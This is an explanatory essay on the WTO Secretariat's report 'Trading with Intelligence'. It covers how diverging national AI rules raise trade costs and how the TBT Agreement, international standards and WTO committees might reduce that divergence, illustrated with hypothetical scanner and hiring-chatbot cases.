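# The WTO report "Trading with Intelligence" on diverging AI rules and the role of trade law

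## What the report is and which trade rules it relies on

*Trading with Intelligence* is a report on artificial intelligence (AI) and international trade by the staff of the World Trade Organization (WTO), known as the WTO Secretariat. The WTO is the Geneva body through which 166 members, most of them countries, negotiate and oversee the rules of trade. The report, published on 21 November 2024, is the Secretariat's first comprehensive study of the subject. It covers topics from customs inspections to the supply of computer chips, and repeatedly warns that governments are writing AI rules that differ unnecessarily, which will raise costs for companies that sell across borders. Such differences, which make firms comply with several sets of rules on the same matter, are usually called regulatory fragmentation.

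Emmanuelle Ganne, Ankai Xu and Lauro Locks are the report's main authors, and Ganne and Xu also coordinated the work. Johanna Hill, a deputy director-general, and Ralph Ossa, who headed the WTO's economic research division, had overall responsibility. In the foreword, the director-general, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, wrote that she wanted to start a discussion of how the WTO could help AI spread and help contain its risks, including fragmentation. Officials, academics and business people attended the launch, according to the WTO's press release that day, *New report examines how artificial intelligence may shape future of international trade*.

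Five outsiders wrote signed opinion pieces for the report, and ten outside academics and other experts answered a survey on what AI might mean for trade law. Nine of those ten also commented on early drafts, and two of them wrote opinion pieces. The survey answers are informed, but they come from people close to the project, so they are not an independent check on the report.

The WTO Secretariat, which wrote "Trading with Intelligence", works for the members but does not speak for them. According to a disclaimer at the front, the text does not necessarily reflect any member's position, does not change any member's rights or obligations, and is not an authoritative interpretation of any WTO agreement. The staff write, for example, that the agreement on product rules leaves governments "ample policy space to regulate AI". Their view should be taken seriously because they work with that agreement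 every day, but WTO adjudicators would be free to disagree if another government challenged an AI law.

The argument itself has four steps:

1. AI affects trade. It lowers the cost of clearing customs, translating and finding buyers, and it raises demand for chips, data and computing services.
2. Governments respond to AI's risks with rules, and the rules differ from country to country.
3. The differences raise costs for firms that trade, most of all for small firms and for poorer countries.
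4. The WTO can help to reduce the differences, using agreements that its members have already accepted and committees in which they already meet.

The first step is the least controversial. In one study the Secretariat cites, a new machine translation system on a digital platform raised trade by 10.9 per cent between pairs of economies whose people used it. The staff state the second and third steps more cautiously, writing mostly of a "risk" of fragmentation and of national measures that "may" lead to it. Small firms suffer most because they have fewer sales over which to spread the cost of lawyers and repeated testing.

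The words "without need" are important to the argument. The Secretariat accepts that governments can have good reasons to regulate AI differently, and it does not want every country to have the same law. It objects to differences that serve no purpose, but who should decide which differences those are remains a hard question. The fourth step also deserves a little suspicion, because the WTO's own staff are the ones saying the WTO is useful. They still held this view in September 2025, when their annual World Trade Report included a chapter, *International cooperation to make trade and AI work for all* (2025), that again called for stronger cooperation at the WTO and beyond.

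### What the WTO does

Members negotiate binding rules at the WTO. A new rule normally needs every member's agreement and then approval at home, so making one is slow. Smaller groups sometimes negotiate without the rest. In June 2024, for instance, 91 members were taking part in talks on electronic commerce, which covered topics such as cybersecurity, data flows and access to source code (the human-readable text of a program).

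Between negotiations, WTO members meet in committees. Many WTO agreements require governments to notify other members of new rules that significantly affect trade. A government that dislikes another's measure can then raise a specific trade concern, a question or complaint made in committee without starting a legal case. The other government explains the measure's purpose and sometimes changes it. The WTO also periodically reviews every member's trade policies, and the Secretariat says AI has come up in recent reviews of China, Canada, Japan and the European Union.

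If talks fail, a member can bring a formal dispute. The two governments first hold consultations, and many cases end there. Otherwise, a panel chosen for the case writes a report, and all WTO members consider whether to adopt it. When the WTO Secretariat published "Trading with Intelligence", no government had brought a dispute over an AI rule, although China had requested consultations in December 2022 over export restrictions on advanced chips. A ruling was also less of a threat because the WTO's Appellate Body had been unable to hear new appeals since December 2019, so a government that lost could appeal and leave the case unresolved.

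This may partly explain why the staff emphasize the committees so much. Okonjo-Iweala's own reason is that the WTO's role as a forum is particularly well suited to a technology as complex, fast-moving and global as AI.

### The basic concepts, applied to one device

Suppose a company in Kenya makes a portable chest scanner whose software marks suspected tuberculosis, and wants to sell the scanner to hospitals in Japan.

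Japan might require by law that every such scanner detect a certain share of confirmed cases. That would be a technical regulation, a mandatory government rule on a product's characteristics. An expert body might separately publish a recommended method for checking scanner software against images from many hospitals. That would be a standard, which is voluntary unless Japan later makes it compulsory and so turns it into a technical regulation. People often confuse the two terms, as the American National Standards Institute points out in its handbook *Technical Barriers to Trade* (2022).

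Someone also has to check whether the scanner meets the requirements. Trade lawyers call this conformity assessment, which the *Trade Guide* from the International Trade Administration, a US government agency, describes as testing and certification procedures. It can be as much trouble for an exporter as the rule itself. If a Kenyan laboratory has already tested the scanner and Japan requires another test, the company pays for testing twice, even if both countries require the same accuracy.

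Two duties of equal treatment recur throughout WTO law. Under most-favoured-nation treatment, Japan must treat the Kenyan scanner no worse than a similar scanner from its best-treated trading partner, say Germany. Under national treatment, it must treat the Kenyan scanner no worse than a similar Japanese one. For goods, national treatment applies once the product has entered the market, so an ordinary tariff at the border does not breach it.

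Neither duty forbids strict rules. Japan could set a very high accuracy threshold as long as it applied the threshold to everyone, though the agreement on product rules also requires that the measure not restrict trade more than necessary. Neither duty does much to prevent fragmentation either. Japan, Brazil and Canada could each treat all suppliers equally and still set three different requirements for the same scanner. The Secretariat therefore cannot rest its case on the ban on discrimination alone, and also turns to international standards and regulatory cooperation.

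Three agreements matter most for the scanner:

- The Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT Agreement) governs technical regulations, standards and conformity assessment for goods. Japan's accuracy rule and its tests would fall under it. The aim, according to the WTO's *Technical barriers to trade*, is that such measures should neither discriminate nor create unnecessary obstacles, while governments stay free to protect health, safety and the environment.
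- The General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) governs measures that affect trade in services. It would come into play if the company kept its software in Nairobi and read Japanese scans over the internet for a fee. Each member lists the service sectors that it opens to foreign suppliers, and national treatment applies only where a member has committed to it.
- The Agreement on Trade-Related Aspects of Intellectual Property Rights (TRIPS Agreement) sets the minimum protection that members must give to patents, copyright, trade secrets and other intellectual property. It bears on whether a rival may copy the scanner's program, and on how far the company can keep the workings secret.

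So one product can fall under three sets of rules, depending on whether the question concerns the machine, the reading of the scans or the code. None of them ensures that the scanner is safe. The TBT Agreement and GATS limit how Japan may regulate scanners, but Japan decides whether to regulate them at all. Okonjo-Iweala acknowledges in the WTO report that the global governance of AI extends beyond trade. "Trading with Intelligence" does not cover the military use of AI.

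### Why AI is harder to regulate than an ordinary product

A traditional X-ray machine keeps the same properties after it leaves the factory, apart from wear, so a regulator can test one and approve the model without further checks. The WTO Secretariat argues that AI disrupts this approach because much of the risk comes from the product's "behaviour" rather than its physical parts. It cites Judge and colleagues (2024), who hold that an AI system's code, unlike the code of every other engineered system, does not determine in advance how the system will act.

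A product's behaviour can also change after the sale. The maker sends out updates, the software may go on learning from new scans, users adjust the settings, and attackers can get in through an internet connection. A certificate issued before the sale may therefore no longer match the product. Lund and colleagues (2023), whom the Secretariat draws on heavily here, describe this problem for medical devices. AI can improve with real-world data, but the device has to remain safe and validated throughout. A regulator can insist on "locked" software, which stays as it was at approval, and lose the improvement, or it can allow the software to keep learning and accept that the approved version will soon be out of date.

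The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law that covers AI across all sectors, aims for a middle course between these options. A "substantial modification" turns a high-risk system into a new system, which needs a new assessment. Changes that come from continued learning do not count if the maker defined them in advance and the original assessment covered them. The scanner's software could therefore go on refining its detection of tuberculosis within preset limits, but the company would need a new assessment to sell it for detecting lung cancer instead. The approach seems sensible, but other governments may define a substantial modification differently, so the same update could require a full retest in one country and none in its neighbour. An AI product may therefore need repeated assessments in each market, whereas an ordinary product needs only one.

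Opacity is a separate problem, which the Secretariat divides into a legal and a technical part. The legal part is that companies usually hold source code as a trade secret, though governments can force them to disclose it to regulators. The technical part is that disclosure may not help, because some systems are so complex that even their programmers, with all the code and data, cannot give an understandable reason for a particular decision. A Japanese official could read every line of the scanner's program and still not know why it flagged one patient and not another.

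How much this opacity matters depends on what the regulator needs to know. Doctors have long prescribed drugs that worked in trials even though nobody fully understood how. A trial on several thousand patients could likewise show that the scanner works, without anyone explaining a single diagnosis. Unlike an approved drug, though, the software can change, and that is when opacity causes the most trouble. A regulator who can't see why the software works can't reliably predict whether it will still work after the next update, and has to test it again.

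Not every contributor thinks these difficulties call for new law. Eduardo Paranhos, a lawyer who heads the AI working group of the Brazilian software association, argues in his opinion piece that existing statutes on privacy, product safety and consumer protection could handle most of the worrying situations. He cites, among other examples, a Brazilian health authority ordinance on software as a medical device. He wants governments to map the gaps in current law first and then regulate high-risk uses of AI instead of its development. His argument is quite convincing for a tuberculosis scanner, since medical regulators were checking devices before sale long before AI, but less so for a general-purpose chatbot, which no existing authority would obviously have to approve.

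The remaining difficulty is that product rules were developed around material harm, such as injury and damage, which people can see and count. The Secretariat adds "immaterial" harm, which includes discrimination, loss of privacy and interference with other fundamental rights. The same fault can cause both. If the company trained its scanner mostly on images from one population, the software might miss the disease more often in another. Each missed case would physically harm a patient, and together they would amount to discrimination against a group. This pattern is hard to spot because each patient sees only one result, and only someone who compares thousands of records would notice it.

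Technical regulations and standards have not usually dealt with harm of this sort, and the staff expect rules on it to be especially prone to fragmentation because societies give different weight to privacy, fairness and human dignity. The problems of changing software and opaque software are at least partly about engineering, so specialists from Kenya and Japan might agree on a common test for them. They could also agree on how to measure the scanner's error rate for each group of patients, but they might still disagree about how large a gap between the groups is acceptable, which testing cannot settle.

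## How national AI rules diverge and what the divergence costs

The WTO Secretariat's best evidence that AI rules differ comes from Johannes Fritz and Tommaso Giardini, who run the Digital Policy Alert, a Swiss-based project that tracks digital regulation. They coded eleven AI rulebooks from seven jurisdictions (Argentina, Brazil, Canada, China, the European Union, South Korea and the United States) paragraph by paragraph. The WTO report cites this work as "Fritz et al. (2024)". The fullest version, *The Anatomy of AI Rules* (Giardini and Fritz, 2024), defines 74 kinds of requirement and links them to five principles from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD).

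Forty-seven governments have endorsed AI principles on inclusiveness, fairness, transparency, safety and accountability. But governments still differ in which principle they stress, in the requirements they use to implement it, and in the scope and wording they give the same requirement.

### One hiring tool in three markets

Suppose a company in Brazil makes a chatbot that interviews job applicants online and ranks them for employers. It wants to sell the chatbot in the EU, the US and China.

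The first difference is in priorities. By Fritz and Giardini's count, China devotes more than 30 per cent of its requirements to fairness and the EU only 15 per cent, while over 40 per cent of the EU's requirements concern accountability. The company's European lawyers would probably spend much of their time on records of who is responsible for what. The US had no comprehensive federal AI law in early 2026, so the company would mostly face older laws there, such as the ban on employment discrimination, which applies whether a person or a program rejects an applicant.

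Governments with the same priority choose different requirements. Both China and the EU pursue fairness by requiring non-discrimination and data protection. China adds content moderation, so the company would have to filter what the chatbot tells applicants. The EU adds human oversight, so a person must be able to overrule a ranking. New York City instead began in 2023 to require a yearly independent bias audit of software that screens candidates.

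Even the shared duty not to discriminate varies in its details. China requires providers of generative AI, which produces text or images, to prevent ethnically discriminatory content. The EU expects makers of "high-risk" systems, such as recruitment software, to check the training data for bias and to keep monitoring for it after the sale. A recruitment chatbot that produces no discriminatory content but ranks applicants in a biased way could satisfy that Chinese rule and still fail in the EU.

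These duties don't contradict each other, though. The company could filter the chatbot's language, audit its rankings and appoint a human overseer, then sell the same product everywhere. It would have to pay for all three, and a small company might decide that one of the markets isn't worth the cost. Fritz and Giardini's percentages don't measure this cost, because they count requirements, not the work each one takes. A single assessment before sale may cost more than complying with a dozen disclosure rules.

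Their sample is also dated. Argentina, Brazil, Canada and South Korea had only legislative proposals at the time. Canada's lapsed in January 2025, and South Korea's law took effect a year later. Fritz was one of the ten experts who answered the WTO's survey, so he is not fully independent of the report. Still, the basic finding holds up. *Artificial intelligence policy worldwide* (Hilliard, Gulley and colleagues, 2026) compared a partly different set of countries, including the United Kingdom and Russia, and also found significant differences.

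### Where the EU, the US and China stand

"Trading with Intelligence" says the most about the EU's AI Act, which it describes as the first comprehensive legal framework for AI. It also discusses President Biden's executive order of October 2023, mainly the order's support for computing hardware and its instruction that agencies work with standards bodies. It mentions China's plans for AI standards and its Global AI Governance Initiative, but says little about the three binding Chinese regulations on specific AI technologies.

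"Trading with Intelligence" counts 25 AI-related regulatory measures adopted by the US in 2023, against one in 2016, and almost 130 passed by the EU since 2017. These counts show how active governments are but don't measure how far their rules diverge, and twenty similar laws would cause a company less trouble than two conflicting ones. Many government initiatives also don't restrict anyone. Only about 18 per cent of the more than 1,000 AI policy initiatives worldwide concern guidelines and regulations, and most of the others deal with governance bodies, funding, skills and similar matters.

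All three positions have changed since the report appeared. The EU amended the AI Act in 2026 through a law called the Digital Omnibus on AI (White & Case). "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (National Law Review, July 2026) gives the new dates for the high-risk duties as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The first date applies to stand-alone uses such as recruitment, and the second to AI inside products that other EU safety laws already cover. A company that launched the hiring chatbot in Europe today would therefore face the Act's bans and EU data protection law, but not yet the high-risk duties on bias and oversight.

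President Trump rescinded Biden's order in January 2025, two months after the WTO report came out. The replacement policy is deregulatory and puts economic competitiveness first, according to Völkerrechtsblog's *When AI Rules Diverge* (2026). China has kept adding rules. Its labelling requirements for AI-generated content took effect in September 2025, and its recent agenda includes rules for finance, self-driving vehicles and chatbots that interact with users emotionally.

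The EU's delay temporarily narrows the practical gap with the US. A company that plans several years ahead must still design for the stricter EU law, and now it also has to guess whether the dates will move again.

The WTO's 2025 World Trade Report later used a simpler grouping, classing the EU, China and Brazil as "rules-based" and the US, the United Kingdom and Singapore as "principles-based", according to the Singapore Economic Development Board. This grouping helps predict whether a company will face a specific AI law, but it is much less useful for predicting what the law will require, since the EU and China are grouped together and would require the hiring company to do quite different things.

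### Copyright, data and chips

Laws that aren't specifically about AI, such as copyright law, diverge too. Japan changed its copyright law in 2018 so that developers may train models on protected works without permission, even for commercial purposes. EU law lets research organisations copy works for scientific data mining if they have lawful access, and lets others do so unless the copyright owner has opted out. The US has no statute on this and has left it to the courts, where the New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023. A training set that is legal in Japan may therefore infringe copyright in the EU. The TRIPS Agreement limits copyright exceptions but doesn't make them uniform.

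Data rules could hurt the hiring company more directly, because it handles applicants' personal details. By early 2023, 40 economies had 96 measures requiring firms to store or process data within their borders, and more than two-thirds of those measures also barred the data from leaving. Violating data rules can lead to large fines, such as the €290 million the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber for sending European drivers' data to the US without adequate safeguards.

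The WTO staff also count export controls on chips as a source of fragmentation. A growing number of advanced economies restrict sales of the most advanced chips and the tools for making them. China, a main target, requested WTO consultations in 2022 and in July 2023 restricted its own exports of two metals used in chipmaking. The controls split the market, but they fit poorly with the rest of the staff's argument because they don't stem from an accidental difference in technical rules. The United States wants to keep certain chips out of China, and a common standard or shared test would not change that.

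### What the data-flow estimates measure

The WTO report cites a joint study with the OECD, which estimates that world GDP would fall by 5 per cent and exports by 10 per cent if all economies fully restricted their data flows. If data rules split along geopolitical lines, global real GDP would fall by more than 1 per cent. The revised version of the study, OECD/WTO's *Economic Implications of Data Regulation* (2025), has slightly lower estimates of 4.53 per cent of GDP and 8.45 per cent of exports for full restriction, and 0.94 per cent of GDP for the split, although its summary still has "more than 1%" for the split.

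All of these numbers concern rules on moving data across borders, not AI regulation. Judging how far they apply to AI rules requires examining the method behind them.

The economists first estimated how much data restrictions reduce trade. They used a gravity model, a standard statistical method that explains trade between countries by factors such as their size and the distance between them, and added an OECD index of restrictions on digital services. Moving from clear safeguards to case-by-case permission for data transfers adds 0.04 points on this index. They then converted the lost trade into the extra cost that would reduce trade by the same amount. If a rule cuts trade by 20 per cent, and each 1 per cent of extra cost cuts trade by 4 per cent, the rule works like a tariff of about 5 per cent. The equivalent cost of the 0.04-point increase ranged from 1.59 per cent for computer equipment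 to 23.07 per cent for "other business services".

Data rules can also help trade, because people buy more readily from firms they trust. To measure this effect, the economists used a 2022 online questionnaire that 85 firms in 32 economies completed. On average, respondents thought the lighter kind of safeguard would raise their data-management costs by 9.5 per cent and their sales by 13.5 per cent. About a third said they didn't know. Because the sample was small, the economists averaged the ratio of extra sales to extra costs over all sectors. They then used this average to convert their trade costs into a trust effect.

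Finally they put both effects into the WTO Global Trade Model, which represents the world economy by region and sector and recalculates prices, output and trade after a change. They ran four scenarios for data flows:

| Scenario | World exports | World GDP |
|---|---|---|
| No country regulates data flows | −2.12% | −0.91% |
| All regions let data flow under safeguards | +3.60% | +1.77% |
| Rival blocs restrict flows to each other | −1.76% | −0.94% |
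| Every country restricts flows to all others | −8.45% | −4.53% |

Abolishing all data-flow rules (first row) would cost almost as much as splitting the world into blocs, because the loss of trust would outweigh the savings. That result depends heavily on the guesses of 85 firms, but it means nobody can fairly use the study as a case against regulation.

The results of the bloc scenario also fit poorly with the Secretariat's claim that fragmentation hurts poorer countries most. High-income economies would lose about 0.9 per cent of GDP and low-income ones about 0.5 per cent, while lower-middle-income economies would gain 0.2 per cent. This is partly because the model assigns many poorer countries to neither bloc and so assumes they face no new restrictions. But poorer countries would gain the most if all countries adopted safeguards, with their GDP rising by 4 to 5 per cent.

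The figures are hard to apply to AI mainly because they describe a different kind of "fragmentation". In the bloc scenario, countries largely stop data from crossing between blocs. The hiring company faces no such barrier under the EU's AI Act, which admits any system that meets its requirements. A 4.5 per cent loss of GDP might be a reasonable first guess for a world in which every country barred foreign AI services, but it can't be used to estimate the cost of preparing three sets of documents. The OECD/WTO economists say they do not provide a "precise measurement" even of current data rules.

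"Trading with Intelligence" cites one result that comes closer to AI. Sun and Trefler (2023) found that adopting AI raises the number of foreign users tenfold, but that the effect is only half as large in countries with strong restrictions on data flows. Data rules therefore seem to hold back trade in AI services, though this result doesn't measure the cost of differing AI laws.

### What the trade simulations measure

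WTO staff also project how much AI could add to world trade by 2040. Trade grows by almost 14 percentage points more than it would without AI in their best scenario, and by just under 7 points more in their worst. For low-income economies, the gains are 18.1 and 6.5 points.

The scenarios differ in two assumptions, one of which is how much AI raises productivity. The optimistic version starts from a Goldman Sachs estimate of 1.5 percentage points a year for ten years, which the staff spread over fourteen years to get about 1.06 points a year. The cautious version starts from the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate of only 0.66 points in total over ten years, which is low partly because he assumes that just 23 per cent of AI projects can be carried out profitably. The staff removed that assumption because they were looking further ahead. They divided 0.66 by 0.23 to get a total gain of about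 2.9 points, more than four times Acemoglu's estimate, or 0.2 points a year over fourteen years.

The other assumption concerns how evenly AI spreads. In the "global synergy" scenarios every region benefits equally from AI, while in the "tech divergence" scenarios the staff scale the gains by each region's AI readiness. They expect AI to cut trade costs in three ways: by halving shipping delays, by removing the cost of having different official languages, and by reducing "compliance costs" by 70 per cent. Here "compliance costs" means the hours exporters spend on customs documents, not the cost of complying with AI laws. The 70 per cent figure comes from the logistics company DHL's experience with document software.

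The scenarios reflect regulation indirectly, because the readiness index includes the quality of a country's regulation. But two countries could both score well and still have incompatible rules, and no scenario varies how similar countries' rules are.

The gap between 14 and 7 is also a shaky measure of the effect of uneven adoption. The best scenario has both wider adoption and much higher productivity growth than the worst, so part of the gap comes from a different guess about how useful AI will be. In the foreword, Okonjo-Iweala nevertheless treats the gap as a sign of what the world would lose if AI failed to spread. Börsen-Zeitung's *WTO warns about global fragmentation in AI regulation* stretches the numbers further, saying that the growth in trade depends largely on how governments design their regulations, a factor the simulations don't test.

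Ten months later, the WTO's *World Trade Report 2025* (2025) made the headline projection that AI could raise trade by nearly 40 per cent by 2040. Even allowing for differences in how the staff measured the two gains, the jump from 14 to 40 is far larger than the gap between the best and worst scenarios of 2024, so neither figure is a sound basis for an argument about regulation.

### The evidence on AI rules themselves

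The WTO report cites Humera Malik, chief executive of Canvass AI, a startup that sells AI to industrial firms, on how AI rules burden companies. She told a WTO workshop in June 2023 that divergent rules strain a company's resources, are hard to follow without specialist knowledge and affect whether it enters a market. Data protection rules add further restrictions. She said that "minimizing complexity and promoting convergence would greatly ease compliance efforts".

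Her account is believable and fits the general point that small firms suffer most. But it is one person's testimony, given without figures a year before the EU adopted the AI Act.

Fritz and Giardini point to larger companies that held back. Meta delayed its AI tools in the EU, Apple kept its own out of Europe and removed generative AI apps from its Chinese store, and OpenAI left China in 2024. These cases are weaker evidence of the effects of diverging AI rules than they seem. Meta's delay followed a request from Ireland's data protection regulator, and Apple blamed competition law, so neither company's decision was mainly about AI rules. Both brought their tools to the EU in spring 2025. OpenAI left China during a technology conflict between the US and China that would have made business difficult even if the two countries had identical AI laws.

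In its 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act, the European Commission estimated the cost of complying with that one regime. The supplier of a typical €170,000 high-risk system would pay about €6,000 to €7,000 for compliance and another €3,000 to €7,500 for verification, or roughly 5 to 9 per cent of the price in total. If other countries accepted the same documents and tests, the supplier would pay this once. If two more countries each required equally expensive work of their own, it would pay three times, and the second and third payments would be the cost of divergence. The real figure presumably lies between these two cases, because much of the work, such as testing for bias, can serve several regulators.

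A proper estimate of the cost would need a measure of how much AI rules differ between each pair of countries, and data on trade in AI products. Fritz and Giardini's coding could supply a first version of the measure. The trade data are harder to get, because customs records don't separate a scanner with AI from one without it, and much of the trade is in online services that never pass through customs. Until someone does this work, the claim that differing AI rules are costly rests on sound reasoning and a few anecdotes, and nothing supports putting the cost at several per cent of world GDP.

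### Which differences are worth their cost

Like the Secretariat, Fritz and Giardini accept that some divergence is legitimate. They consider a universal AI rulebook neither realistic nor desirable, and want governments to make their different rules work together instead.

Another argument for divergence doesn't depend on values. *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* (Crum, 2025) contrasts the hope that the AI Act will become the world's standard with a view of it as one approach among several, which could be improved with lessons from the others. If nobody yet knows whether bias audits or human overseers do more to prevent unfair hiring, it helps that New York tries the first and the EU the second. Any mistakes in a single global rule would apply everywhere. But the experiment is only worthwhile if somebody compares the results, and in the meantime companies pay to comply with different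 rules.

The WTO staff mostly criticize "unintended" fragmentation, but intent is a poor test because a government can deliberately insist on a pointless difference or arrive at a useful one by accident. A better test is whether a government would lose any protection it cares about by accepting another country's version of the rule.

Governments set different deadlines, contents and recipients for the incident reports that a company must send after an AI system causes harm. Some, including the EU and Brazil, require these reports in addition to the notices already required by cybersecurity and privacy laws. A company then fills in forms during an emergency when it should be fixing the fault, so the differing rules undermine the safety they are meant to protect. Governments could adopt a common form at almost no cost.

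The EU bans certain kinds of social scoring, which rates people by their behaviour. The ban expresses a judgement about how authorities and companies may treat people, and the EU would clearly give up something important if it dropped it for the sake of trade.

The EU could argue that a person must be able to overrule the hiring chatbot, however accurate it is, because applicants deserve a human decision. The company could reply that a yearly audit catches more unfair rankings than an inattentive overseer does. Evidence could settle this dispute if the aim is to reduce unfair rankings, but not if the aim is a human decision for its own sake.

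## How the TBT Agreement, standards and cooperation could bring rules closer

WTO law already contains a mild version of the test of whether accepting a foreign rule would reduce protection. Under Article 2.7 of the TBT Agreement, members must give "positive consideration" to treating another member's technical regulation as equivalent to their own if it adequately fulfils the same objectives. A government can consider a request, refuse it and still meet this duty. The WTO Secretariat puts more hope in the agreement's other tools, mainly early notice of new rules, international standards and the acceptance of foreign test results.

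### Japan's scanner rule under the agreement

Suppose Japan drafts a rule requiring tuberculosis scanners to detect 95 per cent of confirmed cases in images from five hospitals. This would clearly be a technical regulation under the TBT Agreement. It is less clear whether a rule requiring manufacturers to keep records of how they manage risk would be one, because the agreement covers production methods only if they are sufficiently connected to the product's characteristics.

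Article 2.9 applies if the draft rule could significantly affect trade and either departs from the relevant international standard or no such standard exists. Japan must then tell the WTO Secretariat which products the rule covers and why, early enough that it can still change the text. It must allow time for written comments (the committee recommends at least 60 days), discuss them on request and take them into account. In an emergency, Article 2.10 lets Japan adopt the rule before taking these steps.

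The Kenyan manufacturer could learn of the draft through ePing, a free email alert service, and ask its own government to comment. Lauro Locks, one of the WTO report's main authors, describes the process as an opportunity for "global public consultation" (Locks (2023), in *Digital trade in the WTO TBT Committee*). Japan must consider the comments but doesn't have to follow them. In April 2024 Kenya itself became the first developing member to notify an AI-specific measure, a code of practice for AI applications.

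The agreement also limits what the rule may contain, because Article 2.1 bans discrimination. If all five hospitals had to be in Japan, Japanese manufacturers would find it much easier to comply than foreign ones, even though the wording treated everyone alike. Japan would need a good reason, such as evidence that software tested elsewhere misses more cases among its elderly patients.

Under Article 2.2, the rule must not restrict trade more than necessary to achieve a legitimate aim, taking account of the harm if the aim isn't achieved. Kenya could propose a less burdensome way of reaching 95 per cent accuracy, but it couldn't insist that 90 per cent was enough, because each government chooses its own level of protection.

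If a relevant international standard exists, Article 2.4 requires Japan to use it as a basis for the regulation, unless the standard would be ineffective or inappropriate. The agreement lists climate, geography and technological problems as examples of reasons to depart from a standard. In a dispute over European sardine labels, the WTO's Appellate Body called a standard ineffective if it can't accomplish the regulation's aim. A standard that allowed 90 per cent accuracy would probably be ineffective for a government that wanted 95. The Appellate Body called a standard inappropriate if it isn't specially suited to the aim, which would probably be true of a testing standard based on adult lungs if the regulation covered scans of children. The exception is wide, but officials can't use it simply because they prefer their own test.

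Under Article 2.5, if Japan's regulation is in accordance with the standard, adjudicators presume that it creates no unnecessary obstacle to trade, and Kenya has to prove otherwise. Japan can't get this benefit by borrowing a few clauses, because a panel that examined Australia's plain packaging for tobacco required a closer match.

The presumption for rules that follow a standard covers only the aims named in Article 2.2, which include health, safety, national security and the prevention of deception. Governments may also pursue fairness, privacy and human dignity, because the list is open, but following a standard on these doesn't earn the presumption. Governments therefore have the least legal incentive to align their rules on the social values where the Secretariat expects rules to diverge most.

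Da Fonseca Azevedo (2024) points out in *Navigating the AI Frontier in International Trade Law* that two further provisions matter for products that keep changing. Article 2.3 requires Japan to drop a rule when the reason for it disappears, or when a less restrictive rule would be enough. For example, if hospitals could reliably monitor scanners in daily use, Kenya might argue that Japan no longer needed such a large trial before sale.

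Under Article 5.2.7, when a manufacturer modifies a product, the authority may check only what it needs to be confident that the product still complies. This should protect the Kenyan company from a full retest after every minor update, though opaque software may still need one.

### China's questions about the AI Act

The EU notified its draft AI Act to the WTO's TBT Committee on 11 November 2021, almost seven months after the European Commission proposed it. According to the notification, which Locks quotes, the draft contained only the "minimum necessary requirements to protect the safety and fundamental rights of persons". The formal list of objectives covers consumer protection and the prevention of deception, health and safety, quality, and harmonisation, but not fundamental rights.

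China raised a specific trade concern in March 2022 and kept raising it until June 2023. Its eight initial points included a request that the EU narrow the definition of an AI system and an objection to regulators' access to source code. It later questioned the testing procedures and whether the penalties were proportionate.

The EU replied that the definition was as technology-neutral as possible, to allow for future developments, and drew on the OECD's. It said the penalties were modelled on its data protection law. China gradually shortened its list and stopped asking for a new definition.

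The text changed before adoption, but probably not because of China. Lachmann (2025), in *Technical Dialogue or Political Statements?*, a study of digital trade concerns based on the committee's minutes, finds that the definition remained broad and was "hardly responsive" to the Chinese request. He cites commentary on a compromise draft, but the final definition is also broad, covering machine-based systems that have some autonomy and infer from their inputs how to produce outputs. Lachmann concludes that the EU used the discussion to explain its law to others rather than to take their advice.

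Timing also limited what China could achieve. The EU's member governments had agreed their position in December 2022, and the European Parliament confirmed its own on 14 June 2023, according to the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). The committee met the following week. The governments and Parliament did most of their bargaining over the final text after that, when China was no longer raising the concern. Members also raised 68 trade concerns at the June meeting, according to eTrade for all's *Members discuss cybersecurity, intangible digital products, raise over 60 trade concerns*, so they could hardly have examined any one of them in depth.

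The exchange had some value because it gave Chinese companies official answers about a law that would affect them, more than a year before its adoption. But it is evidence only that the committee helps governments understand each other's rules, which is a much smaller achievement than bringing the rules closer together.

### What the committee's record can show

The WTO report cites the small number of rulings as evidence that these discussions defuse tensions. From 1995 up to the time of the report, members notified about 56,000 measures under the TBT Agreement and raised about 830 concerns, but only 11 disputes led to rulings on the agreement. By late 2025, there were over 61,000 notifications and 886 concerns, but still only 11 such rulings.

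These numbers are weaker evidence than they seem that the committee prevents disputes. Most of the notified measures would never have caused a dispute, even without a committee. Governments invoked the agreement in 57 cases, though adjudicators ruled on it in only 11. In ten of those 11, a member had raised the matter in the committee before starting the dispute, and discussion had failed to resolve it.

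The breakdown of the appeals system in December 2019 also distorts the comparison. Since then, bringing a dispute has become less attractive, and governments have raised concerns more often. The ratio of disputes to concerns would therefore have fallen even if the committee had resolved nothing.

Counting the concerns members have settled would be better, but the records are poor. The TBT Committee lists 12 concerns as resolved and 13 as partially resolved, none of them digital. The WTO committee on food safety and animal and plant health lists 271 as resolved and 76 as partially resolved, out of about 620. The difference may be mostly in record-keeping. When the WTO's Council for Trade in Goods asked its members in 2025 what had become of their old concerns, they reported close to half as at least partially resolved. Nobody can say how well the TBT Committee works until someone asks its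 members the same question.

Lachmann's results for digital products are discouraging. He found 47 concerns about them in the TBT Committee up to mid-2025, and all but one involved China, the EU or the United States. Governments have raised China's Cybersecurity Law 26 times since 2017 and its Encryption Law 27 times, mostly repeating the same points.

Discussions of narrower measures have gone better. China abandoned a draft rule on computer systems in the insurance industry, and the United States thanked it for clarifying its rules on wireless charging, although some American concerns remained. Discussion seems to work when officials can change a detail without embarrassing their government. That would probably be true of Japan's scanner rule, but the AI Act was a prominent political project.

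No digital trade concern had turned into a formal dispute by late 2025, and WTO adjudicators had never ruled on an AI regulation. The Appellate Body still wasn't functioning. But the EU, China and Japan, though not the United States, belong to an interim arrangement that replaces appeals with arbitration, so a case between any two of those three could still end in a binding decision.

The arguments have spread to other WTO bodies. In June 2026 China attacked the EU's revised Cybersecurity Act in the services council, according to Kanth (2026), *WTO: China slams EU's revised Cybersecurity Act*. The same proposal was among the new concerns raised at the goods council, according to Freight News' *Members address current trade tensions, transparency at Goods Council meeting*.

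### What AI standards cover

The WTO doesn't write standards. Much of the international work on AI standards takes place in SC 42, a joint subcommittee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). By August 2025, SC 42 had published 37 standards and was developing 47 more.

ISO/IEC 22989 defines AI concepts and terms. These definitions matter because a law's definition of an AI system determines which products it covers. If Japan and Brazil used the same definition, the Kenyan company would know that both laws applied to its scanner, though the two laws could still impose completely different duties.

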